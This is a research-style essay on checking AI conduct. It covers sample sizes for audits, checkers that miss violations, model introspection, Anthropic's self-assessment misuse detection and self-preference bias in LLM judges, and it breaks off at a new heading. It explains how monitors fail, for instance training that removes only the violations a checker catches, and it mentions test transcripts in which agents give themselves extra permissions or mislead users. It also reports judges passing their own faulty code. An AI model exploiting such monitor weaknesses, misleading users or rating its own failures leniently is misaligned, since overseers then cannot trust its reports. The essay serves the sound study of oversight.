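If an overseer checks 300 randomly drawn unflagged actions and finds no violations, the violation rate among unflagged actions is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding no violations in 300 draws would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. The upper limit after n checks with no violations is approximately 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such checks. A single violation among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

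This limit on violations among unflagged actions is easy to mistake for a limit on the miss rate, which is the share of all violations that the model fails to flag. Suppose the model takes a million actions and flags 10,000, of which 6,000 are real violations. If 1% of the other 990,000 are also violations, the model has missed 9,900 and caught 6,000, a miss rate of 62%. A clean sample of 300 can't show that the miss rate is much lower than that. To show that it is below 10%, the overseer would need to show that the model missed fewer than about 670 violations, which takes around 4,400 clean cases, and more if violations are rarer.

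The calculation also depends on how the overseer draws the sample. The cases have to be random, and the model must not be able to tell which ones will be checked, or it could behave well only on those. They should also be reasonably independent. Three hundred commands from ten long sessions provide much less evidence than 300 commands from 300 sessions, because one misunderstanding at the start of a session can affect everything after it. The result applies only to the model and the kind of work in the sample, so a new version of the model needs a new sample.

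### Violations that the checker doesn't recognise

The most important assumption is that the checker recognises the violations it sees. If it misses half of them, 300 clean cases show only that the violation rate is below about 2%. If it misses 90%, the limit rises to about 10%, and if it misses all of them, the sample sets no limit on the rate.

Tax audits show how much a check can miss. The IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers to estimate tax evasion. Its auditors found less than 1% of income unreported among the 0.01% of Americans with the highest incomes between 2006 and 2013, which made the very rich look like the most honest taxpayers. But from 2008 the US government pursued foreign banks for their customers' names, and tens of thousands of people came forward with hidden accounts.

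Guyton and colleagues looked for people who had been randomly audited before they came forward. The auditors had flagged fewer than five people in a group of 41 whose foreign accounts they were supposed to check, and fewer than five in another group of 98. If all these people were evading tax at the time, the auditors missed at least 90% of the first group and 96% of the second.

The groups are small, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to the auditors, because anyone they caught had no hidden account left to disclose later. But the same pattern appears in the wider figures. Nearly 7% of people in the top 0.01% disclosed accounts, far more than would be expected from the random audits.

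The Danish audits had the same weakness. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman, 2019) compared random audits in Scandinavia with leaked bank records and tax amnesty disclosures. The audits found that people at every level of wealth evaded less than 5% of their taxes. The researchers used the leaks and disclosures to estimate that the richest 0.01% of households evaded about 25%. That estimate depends on the total wealth held in tax havens, which nobody knows exactly, but this uncertainty does not easily explain so large a gap. The Danish experiment is therefore good evidence about wages and tradespeople's income, but poor evidence about people with offshore accounts.

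The auditors lacked the information they needed. Daniel Reck, one of the American researchers, says in LSE's *Sophisticated tax evasion* that "even excellent auditors have difficulty" finding hidden offshore wealth. Guyton and colleagues add that audits may encourage concealment. Hiding money well has a fixed cost, in lawyers and shell companies, which is worth paying only for someone with a lot to hide and a real chance of being audited. The IRS audited about 17% of the top 0.01% each year, so these people had the most reason to pay it. A developer who trains a model against a checker could have a similar problem if training removes the violations the checker catches and leaves the ones it misses.

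An overseer can measure part of a checker's miss rate by planting known violations among the cases, much as the quality manager in Braithwaite's study slipped weak drug samples into the laboratory's work. If the checker catches 90% of them, the limit from 300 clean cases rises from 1% to 1.1%. But people can plant only the kinds of violation they have already thought of. The Scandinavian authorities learned about many of the hidden accounts outside their audits, from a systems engineer at HSBC's Swiss private bank who copied the records of 30,412 clients. The Danish and Norwegian authorities investigated their own residents on the list and found that 90% to 95% had not reported the income from their accounts.

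## What can a model see in its own conduct that an outside judge cannot?

Unlike the auditors, the owners of the hidden accounts knew where their money was. The best argument for asking a system about its own conduct is that it may also know things an outside judge does not. A language model may have up to three advantages over such a judge.

A model judging its own conduct already has the whole context. After a long coding session, for example, it has processed every instruction, file and error message, while an outside judge has to read them all or rely on a summary. The model is also as capable as the system it judges, because they are the same system, whereas a small classifier may be unable to follow a long program the model wrote. The model may also have some access to its own internal states, such as which part of a question determined its answer.

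An overseer can match the model's context and ability by giving the full transcript to another copy of the model, but the transcript doesn't contain the model's internal states. If models can report those states accurately, a self-assessment could reveal things that no reader of the transcript would find. Otherwise, self-assessment is still an easy way to get a well-informed judgment, but it doesn't provide inside information.

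### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised a test for introspection, by which they mean knowledge about itself that a model could not have derived from its training data. They trained one model to predict its own responses to various prompts, and a second model to predict the first model's responses, using the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model predicts itself better than the second model does, it probably has information that the examples don't contain.

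The questions were about a property of the model's answer instead of the answer itself. For example, a model might get the unfinished phrase "Near the summits of Mount" and have to give the second letter of the word it would have written next. If it would have written "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". If the question had been about the word itself, the model could have just completed the phrase without knowing anything about itself. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

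Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, from 32.6% to 49.4% on unfamiliar tasks. Each model then predicted itself better than the other could:

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
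| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o was the more capable of the two, so lack of ability doesn't explain why it predicted Llama badly. Its accuracy also stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it on any new predictions about itself. Even so, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, so it was not simply repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

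These abilities are narrow. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally simulating its next word and then working out the property it was asked about, which would not work for a long text. The skill also mostly failed to transfer to other tests of self-knowledge. For the tasks where it worked, an overseer could just run the model and look at the answer.

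The failure most relevant to oversight concerns outside influence. Binder and colleagues tested whether a model could predict when a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but it had no advantage over GPT-4o, which was right about Llama 76.5% of the time when given the same examples.

### Can a model explain why it gave an answer?

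A later study found a clear advantage for self-report on a similar question. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: A" added at the end. They ran each question with and without the hint to see whether the hint changed the answer. Then they trained Qwen to predict how removing the hint would affect its own answer, and trained a Llama model of the same size to make the same predictions about Qwen.

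Qwen gave a fully correct report in 83.4% of cases, and Llama in 58.1%. Qwen's advantage was smaller in predicting how its answer would change if the researchers altered part of its internal activity, with Qwen right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%.

Without the training, Qwen was very poor at reporting whether a hint had influenced it. It answered that the hint mattered in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint mattered in about half. An overseer who asked would usually have gotten the answer "no", whether or not that was true.

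It is hard to say why Li and colleagues found an advantage where Binder and colleagues found none, since the models and the tasks both differed. But Li and colleagues' results depend on an independent way to establish the truth, which most requests for self-explanation lack. They ran the question again without the hint and trained the model on the verified answers. This is close to what the colleges did in Gujarat when they repeated the auditors' readings. Few explanations of real conduct are as easy to check, because an agent's decision may depend on thousands of earlier steps.

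The advantage also isn't limited to the model itself. In another task, Li and colleagues trained several models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B, meaning patterns of internal activity that respond to a particular kind of text, such as the names of cities. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family, scored 77.0, which was not significantly different, while the unrelated Qwen scored 70.3. A Llama model almost nine times larger scored 74.1 at best. Having internal activity similar to that of the model under study helped, so a closely related model may be able to detect much of what the model can detect in itself.

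*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) cites two further studies from 2026 that found a self-advantage, but Garg's own experiment showed a limit. When models with different trained characters judged stories, belonging to the same model family as the author did not help a judge recognise the author's character.

### The case against introspection

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation for such advantages. Models trained on different data will have different habits, and each may find its own easier to learn. A model could then predict itself better than an outsider could, even without looking inward. The study therefore asked 21 models questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and checked whether each model's answers matched its own internal word probabilities better than they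 matched those of a very similar model. It found no evidence that they did.

The models in that study had no special training in introspection, so the result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, whose untrained model also did badly. Familiar habits don't explain Binder and colleagues' experiment with changed behaviour as easily, because the habits were new. But both positive results came from models first trained on thousands of answers whose truth the researchers knew.

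In *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded a model's internal activity associated with a concept, added that activity while the model was doing something else, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best settings. It almost never reported an injection when there had been none.

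Researchers have since disagreed about how much this shows. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites a study by Fornasiere and colleagues, which reports that models recognise random noise in their own activity, and another by Lederman and Mahowald, which concludes that the introspection is "content-agnostic". The second finding suggests that a model can notice a disturbance without being able to tell what it is. That ability might still be useful as an alarm, but it would not let a model explain why it approved a dangerous command, which is what an overseer usually wants to know.

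Li and colleagues warn that better self-explanations could lead people to trust them too much. They argue that in high-stakes cases someone should always check a model's explanations against more rigorous methods, such as experiments on its internal activity.

### Asking Claude about the conversation it has just had

Self-assessment can be useful even if models have no access to their internal states. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system at Anthropic that depends mainly on context and ability. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking the model to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude's response records:

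- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request;
- what kind of harm it involves;
- how high a priority it should have for human review;
- whether Claude refused;
- one sentence explaining the assessment.

Most of this concerns the user's conduct, not Claude's. But when Claude has helped with a harmful request, flagging the conversation also reveals Claude's own mistake.

Self-assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. While a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results in a KV cache. When Claude finishes a reply, the cache already covers the conversation, so the system only has to process the assessment instruction and generate a short response. A separate classifier would have to read everything from the beginning. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审*, a Chinese report on the system (凤凰网 [Phoenix News], 2026),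 self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run the model, while some separate classifiers use nearly a quarter of a system's computing power. The user doesn't see the assessment, and the system leaves it out of the rest of the conversation.

Phoenix News also describes how Anthropic trained Claude for this. A more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. At this stage, Claude learned only from the assessments, not the conversations before them, so the harmful examples did not teach it to behave badly. Anthropic then rewarded Claude in simulated conversations for getting the format, the type of harm and the refusal field right, and for giving a priority close to the one Mythos Preview gave.

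On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure how often self-assessment agreed with the classifier, not how often it was correct. The classifier was a language model prompted with written instructions, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* states that the company's classifiers are Claude models.

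Suppose 1,000 conversations are truly harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 624. The published figure doesn't cover the other 200. Self-assessment might catch all of them or none, so its true detection rate could be from 62% to 82%. Some of its "false positives" could also be real harms that the stronger classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues say that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify, so it probably catches harms the classifier misses at least sometimes.

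There is good evidence that more capable models are better at detecting violations. Phoenix News reports a test of four models of different sizes, in which the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. The 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%, so the two tests probably differed. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of these harms hardly fell. Claude seems to have applied a general understanding of harm instead of memorising a list. These results support the argument in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* that spotting misuse is a capability like any other, so developers should consider using more powerful models for it.

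### What if the same words sway both judgments?

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out the main weakness of self-assessment. If a user has persuaded Claude to answer a request it should have refused, the persuasive words are still in the conversation when Claude assesses it. A separate classifier may understand less of the conversation, but those words have not already persuaded it.

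Several things may reduce this problem. In the assessment, Claude answers a different question from the user's, one that Anthropic trained it specifically to answer. The evidence also now includes the reply, and a finished script for defrauding people may look worse than the request for it did. Anthropic uses the results for later review instead of blocking replies immediately, so users don't learn from a block which requests Claude flagged. The auditors in Gujarat similarly didn't know which of their readings the colleges would repeat.

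But the 78% figure cannot tell us whether these measures are enough, because it combines conversations in which Claude refused with those in which it helped. Imagine 1,000 harmful conversations with these results:

| What Claude did | Conversations | Flagged | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 900 | 765 | 15% |
| Helped | 100 | 15 | 85% |
| Total | 1,000 | 780 | 22% |

In this invented example, the overall detection rate is 78%, but the check misses 85 of the 100 cases in which Claude did something wrong. The real split could be much better. Measuring the miss rate separately for conversations in which Claude helped, using a judge that did not take part in them, would answer O'Shei's objection. Khullar and colleagues found that models judged code less accurately in the same reply that produced it, which is a reason to run this test even for users who aren't trying to persuade anyone.

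The system's successes can't settle the question either. Phoenix News reports that the system found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate investment scams. These cases are strong evidence that self-assessment is worth having, but they don't show how many similar customers the system has missed.

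O'Shei recommends combining self-assessment with fixed controls that the model can't talk itself out of. Anthropic also treats it as one layer among several.

### Why most of the flags may be wrong

Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, and treat Anthropic's rates as the true rates. Self-assessment flags 78% of the harmful conversations, or 780. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 9,990. Only about 7% of the 10,770 flags are correct.

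In general, if h is the share of conversations that are harmful, d the share of harmful conversations that the check detects, and f its false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = (d × h) / (d × h + f × (1 − h))

The result depends heavily on h:

| Harmful conversations | True flags per million | False flags per million | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
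| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |

Catching more of the harmful conversations would barely help. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful, only 9% of the check's flags would be correct even if it caught every harmful one. For half of its flags to be correct, the check would need to cut its false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.08%.

A flag that is right 7% of the time can justify a closer look at a conversation, but it is a bad reason to ban someone. Flagging narrows a million conversations to about 11,000 and raises the share of harmful ones from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 14. Reading all of the flagged conversations at two minutes each would take people around 360 hours. Reviewers can use the priority scores to start with the conversations that Claude rated most serious, where its agreement with the stronger classifier was also highest.

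Anthropic also groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious ones to its safety team, according to Phoenix News. This helps distinguish harmful customers from those flagged by mistake. For example, a customer with 100 harmless conversations in a day can expect one false flag, while a customer with 10 harmful conversations out of 100 can expect nearly nine flags in total. If the errors are independent, a rule that selects accounts with at least five flags would catch the harmful customer more than 99% of the time and the harmless one only about 0.3% of the time.

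Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A novelist writing about murder or a company testing its own network for weaknesses may set off the same false alarm repeatedly. Grouping removes scattered mistakes, but it can make a repeated mistake about one customer look like strong evidence.

### Is it easier to judge than to do?

Judging a piece of work is often easier than doing it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 9,797, but only seconds to check that 97 × 101 does. If judging were always as hard as doing, self-assessment would be of little use, because a model that couldn't write safe code would be equally unable to tell that its code was unsafe.

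A critic also needs to find only one serious flaw to reject a program, while the programmer has to get every line right. But the critic loses this advantage if it has to certify that the program has no flaws. A model may therefore be much better at reporting a problem than at approving an action.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of this idea at OpenAI. The researchers trained models to write critiques of summaries, which helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted. Larger models were better at criticising their own work on most tasks, even though that work was harder to criticise. They could also use their critiques to improve their summaries.

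Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could produce answers, tell good answers from bad ones, and say what was wrong with an answer. They found signs that even large models had relevant knowledge they left out of their critiques. A self-critique that mentions no problems is therefore weak evidence that the model has detected none.

Models also judge less reliably when they have many rules to apply. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave Claude Haiku 5.5 a reply that told a parent to try melatonin, a sleep aid, on a 10-year-old for a few weeks, without suggesting a doctor. The model found a violation when it checked the reply against a single rule on regulated advice, but not when it checked the reply against a long set of rules that included this one. Every model they tested became less consistent as the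 set grew, almost always by becoming more lenient. Asking the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did.

This may matter for Anthropic's system, which asks one general question about every kind of harm. The company's separate classifiers can each look for a specific kind of harm, which costs more but may avoid some of this leniency.

The advantage of judging over doing is probably smallest when nobody can quickly check the answer, as when a model has to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. A model judging misuse can use a written policy and many clear examples, but nobody may know what a research proposal is worth until someone has spent months on it. Experts could say which proposal they prefer, but they may disagree, and a judge trained to match their opinions would also learn their mistakes. A model assessing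 its own research plan would face the same difficulty and might also favour its own work.

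## Do models favour their own work?

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to rate its own outputs above others of equal quality. It is hard to measure, since a model may rate its own outputs higher because they are better. If a strong model's answers are compared with a weak model's, a fair judge should choose the strong model's nearly every time, even when the judge is the strong model.

Developers use judge models to rank competing systems and to score answers during training. A judge that favours its own answers could distort a ranking. Pombal, Rei and Martins warn in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that such a model could also learn to produce answers it scores highly instead of getting better at the task.

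### Ten pairs of answers

Suppose a judge model compares ten of its own answers with ten from another model, and we know which answer in each pair is better.

| | Own answer is better | Rival's answer is better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks its own | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Judge picks the rival's | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The judge prefers its own answer in eight of ten comparisons, but six of those choices are correct, and researchers call them justified (or legitimate) self-preference. The other two are harmful self-preference, because the judge chooses its own answer over a better one. It also once chooses the other answer when its own is better.

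Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, correct the raw figure by subtracting a gold rating, meaning the best available estimate of the true one. They call the result the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

DBG = share of pairs in which the judge prefers its own answer − share in which the gold judge does

Here it is 80% − 70%, or 10 percentage points. Another approach is to look only at the pairs the judge should have lost. It chose its own answer in 2 of those 3, a harmful self-preference rate of 67%. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, show how the two measures fit together. If a is the share of pairs in which the judge's answer is better, h the harmful rate, and j the share of its better answers that it correctly prefers, then

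DBG = (1 − a) × h − a × (1 − j)

In the example, that is 0.3 × 0.67 − 0.7 × 0.14, or about 0.2 − 0.1. The first term is credit the judge wrongly gave itself, and the second is credit it wrongly withheld from itself. A judge that made two mistakes in each direction in ten judgments would have a DBG score of zero despite being wrong four times. The DBG score is therefore useful for ranking models fairly, but the harmful rate is more useful to an overseer who needs to know whether a model will catch its own failures.

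Chen and colleagues took their gold ratings from the majority vote of three other models. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B judged that its answers beat those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama's judgments gave 50.0%. The gold rating was 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated its own work, even though it rated that work higher than Llama did. The gold ratings are rough, since they matched human judgments on 74% of the 100 pairs that people also judged. The overall win rates were still close (66% against 63%) because many of the disagreements cancelled out.

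The DBG score also depends on how good the rival's answer is. Chen and colleagues model the chance that a judge prefers its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is the answer's lead in quality, b is the judge's bias, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If the two answers are equally good, a bias of b = 1 raises the chance from 50% to 73%, which gives a DBG score of 23 points. If the judge's answer is far better, with δ = 3, the same bias raises the chance only from 95% to 98%, which gives a score of 3 points. The DBG score is therefore a poor way to compare judges that faced rivals of different strength.

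### Recognition, familiarity or guessing?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) gave the first influential explanation of why models favour their own work. In tests on summaries of news articles, models could often tell their own summaries from others, an ability called self-recognition. Models that were better at this favoured their own summaries more. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) strengthened both the ability and the favouritism.

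Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered a simpler explanation the same year in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. A judge may like text that is familiar to it, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to one of the n words before seeing it. If it gave every word a 1 in 4 chance, the perplexity is 4. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model. Under this explanation, the judge would score someone else's answer just as highly if it were written the same way, and would not need to recognise its own.

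Both explanations assume that models do favour their own work. Chen and colleagues found by far the highest DBG scores among small models. The version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 41.7 points, against 2.1 for the version with 14 billion. But a small model may score high because it cannot judge answers at all. If its own answers deserve to win 8% of the time and it picks at random, it will choose them 50% of the time and get a DBG score of 42 without favouring them.

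Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior answer, and had the judge compare that substitute with the same rival answer. If the judge is merely guessing, the swap should make no difference. Only the extra preference for its own bad answer counts as self-preference:

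self-preference = P(prefers its own bad answer) − P(prefers another model's bad answer)

They applied this to 37,448 comparisons, reproducing four earlier sets of experiments. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared and 10.4% remained. About half of the individual results were still statistically significant. The average hides large differences between judges:

| Judge and task | Prefers its own bad answer | Prefers another model's bad answer | Difference (points) |
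|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, following instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, following instructions | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The smallest Qwen model chose at random. Larger Qwen models chose their own bad answers less often, but more of the cases where they still did so reflected real self-preference, which was about 5 points at 7 billion parameters, 9 at 14 billion and 12 at 32 billion. Larger models are certainly better judges, but on this evidence they also favour their own work more, contrary to Chen and colleagues' earlier conclusion that they are less biased.

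The GPT-4 row comes from a rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' summary experiment. In the rerun, GPT-4 judged its own weak summaries more harshly than other models' weak summaries. This is a reason to be cautious about the original finding, but it doesn't prove the finding wrong. The control matches answers by outcome, and a summary that narrowly lost is better than one that lost badly, so GPT-4 may have had good reason to prefer some of the substitutes. Roytburg and colleagues also tried stricter matching, such as using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar but less precise results overall.

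A judge that is guessing needs a different remedy from one that favours its own work, because hiding who wrote an answer will not help it tell good answers from bad.

### Code that fails its tests

Pombal and colleagues tested for self-preference in rubric grading, in which the judge answers yes or no to each item on a list of requirements instead of giving an overall score. In part of their study, they avoided gold judges by using tasks a computer can mark. For each item in their programming test, for example, the judge had to say whether a program would pass a particular automated test. The researchers knew the answer because the benchmark, LiveCodeBench, includes the tests.

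They counted each failed item that a judge passed as a miss, and compared the judge's miss rates on its own and other models' outputs:

ratio = miss rate on own outputs / average miss rate on unrelated models' outputs

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and dividing in this way allows for judges that are lenient to everyone. These are five of the twelve judges on the programming task:

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Miss rate, own code | Miss rate, unrelated models' code | Ratio |
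|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of the twelve, at 97%, yet it passed 128 of its own 337 failures (38%). Its accuracy was high because it judged other models' code so well and because most of its own code worked. A developer who chose it as a reviewer for its accuracy would have had little warning of how often it passed its own failures.

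The ratio can exaggerate the difference, however. GPT-5's ratio is very large partly because it missed almost nothing in other models' code. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio is only 1.3, but its two miss rates differ by 20 points, over half the size of GPT-5's gap. On a benchmark for following simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 1.5, but it failed only 32 items and wrongly passed 7 of them when judging its own answers, so chance could explain that result.

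GPT-5's failures might be harder for any judge to spot, because a good programmer's remaining bugs are subtle. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all twelve judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three groups that were moderately to very hard to judge. Among easier programs, it wrongly passed none of its own failures. When they compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, the ratio was between 5 and 12.

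These checks make general difficulty an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that GPT-5 was favouring itself. A bug may be easy for most judges to find but hard for GPT-5. It presumably wrote the faulty line because it took the line to be correct, and it may well make the same mistake when it judges the program. In that case GPT-5 is failing to detect the fault rather than withholding it, so asking it to be fair would not help.

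### What remained after matching

Pombal and colleagues also tested the older explanations. They divided each judge's outputs into four groups by length and found that the self-preference ratio on the programming task rose from 0.9 for the shortest group to 5.3 for the longest. Longer programs are probably harder to check. The ratio rose slightly on medical conversations, from 0.96 to 1.10, and showed no steady trend on simple instructions.

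To test familiarity, they compared outputs with similar perplexity for the same judge. If familiarity fully explained the ratio, it should have fallen to 1. Among the most predictable outputs, it was 1.48 for programming, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for instructions, though chance could explain the difference from 1 for instructions. Familiarity therefore doesn't fully explain the results, but the test is limited because too few of the judges' own outputs had higher perplexity to allow a comparison there.

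The results differed more clearly when split by whether the judges recognised their own outputs. The researchers asked nine judges whether they had written each output. On the programming task, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own outputs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. The ratios were 1.01 and 0.78 for medical conversations, and 1.16 and 1.09 for instructions.

This fits Panickssery and colleagues' view that models favour work because they recognise it. It also fits the reverse explanation, because a judge may be more likely to answer that it wrote a program if it thinks the program is correct. Asking judges about authorship cannot show which explanation is right. GPT-5 and the two Claude models were not among the nine judges, so the result does not explain the largest ratio in the study.

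Giving a judge more time to reason did not make it fairer. On the instruction task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% with extra reasoning, but its ratio also rose, from about 1.0 to 1.6. The reasoning may have helped it find other models' mistakes more than its own.

On answers that a program could not check, the bias was large enough to affect a ranking. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. Compared with a panel of five judges, and after allowing for its general strictness, GPT-5 scored itself 4 to 5 points too high out of 100. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, scored itself nearly 11 points too high. The Llama models did not favour themselves. Self-preference was greatest on topics such as communication and emergency referrals, where the criteria leave more room for interpretation.

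### Twenty models, three directions

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether models favour their own answers over others of roughly equal quality, instead of looking for mistakes. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

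The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own:

bias = P(picks its own in both orders) − P(picks a given other answer in both orders)

Without subtracting the baseline, a judge whose choice often changed with the order of the answers would appear biased against its own work. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.23. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three were close to neutral.

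The quality of a model's answers had no clear relationship with its bias. Of the thirteen models that were good at telling clearly better answers from worse ones, six favoured themselves, four favoured others and three were roughly neutral. A few of the negative results mean little, because those models could hardly judge at all. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, identified the clearly better answer only 55% of the time.

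Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove a judge's general preferences, but it only partly does. Suppose a judge favours long answers and also writes them. When it compares answers from two other models, either is equally likely to be longer, so the preference averages out of the baseline. When it compares its own long answer with a shorter one, the preference counts as self-preference. The definition of equal quality is also loose, since the two scoring models differed by more than 0.25 on about half of the individual answers. LongCat's result may therefore combine partiality with a genuine disagreement about what makes a good answer. An outside observer could not tell the two apart, and either would distort a ranking in LongCat's favour.

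*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a more consistent pattern. It examined judges that handle images as well as text, and all of them showed self-preference, which was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively weak in GPT-4o.

### A name on the work

Anthropic uses Claude models to review transcripts of other Claude models for misconduct, so favouritism would directly weaken its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an experiment that tested for this bias. A weaker model produced transcripts of an agent at work, and in some of them the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. A judge model scored the conduct for safety on a ten-point scale. Its prompt attributed the transcript either to Claude or to another company's leading model, and the researchers measured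 how much the name changed the score.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when it thought it was judging Claude, especially if the prompt reminded it that it was Claude too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of four versions of the test. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points. An earlier version of Mythos Preview favoured Claude by less than 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

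For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people.

These findings can all be true because the experiments measure different things. Anthropic used transcripts from a model that it was not testing, so that the judges could not recognise their own work. The experiment therefore shows only whether a judge favours work because of the name attached to it. A judge that is impartial about names could still overlook faults in text that it would have written itself. GPT-5, for example, passed its own faulty programs even though they weren't labelled as its own.

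How much a model favours its own work also depends on the type of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the model most biased against itself in Yang and colleagues' test of everyday answers, but in Pombal and colleagues' programming test it missed failures in its own code almost twice as often as in unrelated models' code. It may prefer other models' prose and still overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes in code. A single score for self-preference would hide this difference, and a low score on one task is poor evidence about another.

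Epoch compared a model's own report with a person's, so a model might also prefer its own because it prefers the way language models write in general. Adding another model's report to the comparison would help separate that from self-preference. Epoch's comparison is still close to the one a company needs when deciding whether a model may approve its own work in place of an employee's.

### Hiding the author

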